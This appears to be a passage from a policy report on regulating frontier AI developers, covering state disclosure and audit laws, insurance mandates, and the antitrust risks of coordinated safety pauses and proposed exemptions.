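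The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. California's attorney general can act on such a statement without showing that it misled consumers. Large developers must also send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These reports could give the state early warning about unreleased models, but rivals trying to keep pace with one another would not see them.

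Before passing the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and gave developers with revenue below $500 million lighter duties, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They also exempted false statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. This exemption reduces the risk to honest companies, which matters if fear of lawsuits makes them promise less.

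The maximum penalty under SB 53 is now $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue. A company that wanted to release a profitable model early might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to comply, unless it also feared the publicity.

A company must write a framework, but it decides how much to put in it. If each specific commitment carries a 5 per cent chance of an accidental breach in a year, a company with 20 commitments has a 64 per cent chance of at least one breach, compared with 23 per cent for a company with five. The more careful company faces more legal risk because it promised more. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited, and questions whether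 disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

Companies can also redact parts of the framework that contain trade secrets or would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Investigators can therefore check later what a company promised, even if the public could not read it.

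New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the amended act follows the same basic template as California's law. A company can probably use much of the same framework in both states, which lowers its costs but also means a weak framework will satisfy both laws.

### What Illinois adds

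Illinois included the independent audit requirement that California had removed. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

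Unlike the White House accord, the Illinois law requires companies to publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Wang and colleagues had difficulty scoring companies that may have complied in private, and publication removes much of that difficulty.

However, auditing compliance does not correct a weak framework. A company that kept all five of its easy promises should pass, while one that kept 18 of 20 demanding promises would have two failures to report. Outside certification of Responsible Care had the same limit. Auditors may also be lenient if the company they audit can replace them the next year.

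No federal law imposes similar duties. Tam reports in *United States* that, by late November 2026, members of Congress had proposed bills to require audits, incident reporting and tests before release, but none had become law.

### Insurance as a condition of doing business

A developer may take too few precautions because it could never pay for the worst accident it might cause. Suppose a company has assets of $2 billion and a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. Precautions costing $50 million would halve that chance, saving society $100 million on average. But the company can lose only its $2 billion, so the precautions would save it just $20 million on average, and it does not take them.

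Now suppose the law requires the company to carry insurance for the full $10 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $200 million without the precautions and $100 million with them. The company therefore saves $100 million by spending $50 million. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precautions. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company again has no reason to take them.

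Insurance could also make joining an industry's safety body effectively compulsory. Policyholders in a mutual insurer own it and pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. If the law required developers to have insurance, and the mutual sold it only to members of the safety body in good standing, a developer that refused to join or failed its inspections could not legally operate. Nuclear power comes close to this, because the industry's mutual insurer uses ratings from INPO, the industry's safety body, when it sets premiums and coverage.

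In a study of regulation by insurance, Trout favours a carefully designed insurance mandate for frontier AI. It would cover catastrophic rather than routine losses and encourage developers to set up a specialized insurer or a mutual. Developers could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the same owners would still bear the risk and no outsider would check it.

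An insurance mandate could fail if insurers misjudge the risk, which is likely for a kind of disaster that has never happened. They might charge too little and go bankrupt, or charge so much that only the richest companies could operate. No insurer could pay for the largest disasters. American law caps the nuclear industry's total liability for an accident, and a similar cap for AI would leave the public to bear any losses above it.

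A mutual owned by the largest laboratories could also set terms that newcomers could not meet. Because its inspectors would learn the secrets of competing companies, it would need strict rules on what they could share. Both are also antitrust concerns, and antitrust law affects almost any agreement between AI companies.

### Why a joint pause is riskier than a joint test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". For most agreements between competitors, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification.

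Joint testing usually belongs in the first group. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and each remained free to decide how to act on the results. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) presents the exercise as an example of useful cooperation, though its limit to public models may reflect fear of regulators. Testing unreleased models would be riskier, because it could reveal when a rival planned to launch a product and what the product could do.

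In a joint pause, competitors agree not to develop or sell something. A court could treat this as a limit on output and refuse to consider their reasons. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow down together with a much more defensible one, in which companies invest jointly in safety research but each sets its own timetable.

The per se rule might not apply. Courts sometimes decline to use it when they have little experience of a type of agreement, or when an industry cannot offer its product without some cooperation among rivals. Sports leagues, for example, need common rules. But the companies could lose even under the rule of reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The court called this argument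 an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A laboratory could argue that the risk of a global catastrophe is different from the risk of poor engineering, but it might take years in court to find out whether judges agreed.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both statements as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk.

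The complaint contains only allegations, and the companies may have reached no agreement. A company can lawfully slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. But the suit shows a conflict between antitrust law and the economics of pledges. A promise to slow down if rivals do the same protects a company from being the only one to hold back, much as a minimum-participation clause does, but it also looks more like an offer to competitors than an unconditional promise would. By June 2026, Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, a conditional statement that might add to its antitrust risk.

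### Coordinated pausing, from a voluntary promise to a contract

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for a joint pause in 2023. As Felstead describes it, the scheme starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. None of them publishes related research during the pause. Researchers then study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

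Coordinated pauses give AI companies less reason to hide that a model has failed. Suppose the leading laboratory is three months ahead and needs a six-month pause. Pausing alone would put it three months behind, but it would keep its lead if its rivals also paused for six months. The rivals would lose a chance to overtake it, so they may claim that their models are not similar enough for the pause to apply.

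How well the scheme deals with this and how much legal risk it carries both depend on how binding it is. In a hypothetical case, there are three laboratories, A, B and C, and A's model has failed.

In the purely voluntary version, A pauses, and B and C decide separately whether to follow, under public pressure. The antitrust risk is low because there is no agreement, but B and C can ignore the pressure. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

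In another version, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models. When A's model fails, the auditor informs B and C, each of which has promised the auditor to pause in that case. A can no longer hide a failure by choosing easy tests. Felstead considers this version easier to defend, because an independent auditor applies objective tests and the laboratories do not negotiate over when to stop. But A's failure still halts work at B and C, and a court might treat the three contracts as a single agreement to limit output.

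In the contractual version, A, B and C promise one another to hire a third party to test their models, to report failures and to pause. If C carries on instead of pausing, A and B can point to a clear breach. This version does the most for compliance but carries the greatest antitrust risk, since a court might condemn the contract per se. The contract may also be unenforceable, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements. C could then break its promise without paying damages, while customers could sue all three laboratories for having made it. The model by Han and colleagues in which commitments work best assumes that teams can punish a partner that breaks its word, which antitrust law may prevent.

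Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. These include the commitment itself, the duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties for leaving. In Alaga and Schuett's remaining version, a law or regulation requires the pause, which avoids the problem because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

### Guidance, an exemption or a legal duty

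Most safety work may need no change in antitrust law. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the US Department of Justice's antitrust division, argues that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both positions and adds that a coordinated slowdown raises harder questions than sharing information about threats.

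The proposed remedies differ in whom they bind and whether they could cover a pause.

| Remedy | Effect on federal enforcers | Effect on private lawsuits | Could it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines or policy statement | Explains how they expect to act | None directly, though courts may find it persuasive | Yes, if it says so |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department gives its view of one proposal | None directly | Yes, for that proposal |
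| Existing law on joint research | Courts apply the rule of reason | Can limit damages to the actual loss | No, unless Congress amends it |
| Exemption for sharing safety information | Prevents action on covered exchanges | Prevents claims over covered exchanges | Probably not |
| Legal duty to pause | Removes most of the risk | Removes most of the risk | Yes |

Antitrust guidance is the quickest remedy. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They could issue a similar one for AI. They could also replace their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines protected collaborations that fell within "safety zones", but one zone required the partners' combined market share to be no more than 20 per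 cent, and another required at least three independent research efforts outside the group. An AI agreement that included the firms it most needs would lose this protection, so new guidelines would have to define the zones differently.

Guidance can't stop customers or state attorneys general from bringing antitrust suits. The existing law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers more protection. If a pact caused customers $100 million in losses, they could normally claim $300 million, but only $100 million if the companies had properly registered a joint venture that the Act covers. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests Congress could add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and allow for outside review.

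A full antitrust exemption would give companies more certainty, but a mistake in its wording could protect a cartel. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that covers exchanging information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. The draft would let agencies seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. It seems better suited to the kind of sharing that members of the Frontier Model Forum already do than to an agreement to stop work.

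The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, though it gives no count. One expert objected even to agencies weighing lost competition against greater safety, arguing that they have no expertise in that comparison and could then be asked to weigh other social goals too.

Government participation reduces antitrust risk only if the government requires companies to act. In the Socony-Vacuum case of 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their programme to raise prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. A pause that companies agreed at a meeting with officials could be just as vulnerable. Congress could solve the antitrust problem by ordering developers to stop when their models crossed a specified danger threshold. The pause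 would then no longer be voluntary, and it would bind companies that would never have signed a pledge. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### Do large companies want rules that keep rivals out?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He suspects that leading AI companies want rules that protect them from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei described the waiver he wanted as narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad one.

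There are good reasons to suspect that safety commitments give large or leading companies an advantage. A fixed cost such as an annual audit burdens a small company more than a large one. A joint pause could protect the leaders even if it cost nothing to administer, because a laboratory three months ahead at the start would still be three months ahead at the end. One of the Chamber's experts also pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

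This charge doesn't fit the state laws well. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so small companies avoid most of the cost. But a small company could still build a dangerous AI model. If the least careful developer determines the risk, as in Polborn's model, an exemption that protects competition could free that developer from the heaviest duties.

The large companies do not all want the same thing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that a general slowdown is unnecessary, although Meta could presumably benefit from any protection against new rivals. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for an exemption, which puts a burden on Anthropic but not on smaller rivals. Holland & Knight note that this step requires no coordination among competitors.

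A company can sincerely fear a disaster and also expect to profit from a rule against it, as DuPont did from the ban on CFCs. The details of the rule are therefore better evidence of whether it would keep rivals out than the company's motives are. A duty that grows with a model's capabilities would do little to exclude rivals if testing methods were freely available and the auditor did not work for the incumbents, while a licence that only an industry board could grant would do much more.

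### Flexibility and the power to weaken a promise

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that they can adapt faster than statutes. In gene synthesis, developers updated their screening software without needing a legislature's permission after researchers showed that AI tools could disguise toxins. Illinois, by contrast, will not require audits until almost 18 months after its governor signed the law, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) dates to 6 July 2026. One of the Chamber's experts worried that technology could make an act of Congress obsolete, and preferred agency guidance because it is easier to change or withdraw.

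But a company that can quickly strengthen a promise can also quickly weaken it. Anthropic did this with its pledge to pause, and no outsider had to approve the change.

California's law leaches companies some of this flexibility. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it without new legislation, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly, but a company willing to accept the criticism can still lower its standards and then comply with the lower ones.

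A minimum standard in the statute would prevent that, but it could become outdated. Laufer and colleagues show that it could also reduce safety if legislators imposed too low a standard on the wrong firm. A regulator with the power to update the standard could respond faster than a legislature, but it would need staff who understood the models and could resist pressure from the companies. Nuclear power combines the two approaches. The federal licence sets a minimum, and INPO can raise its own standards without waiting for Congress.
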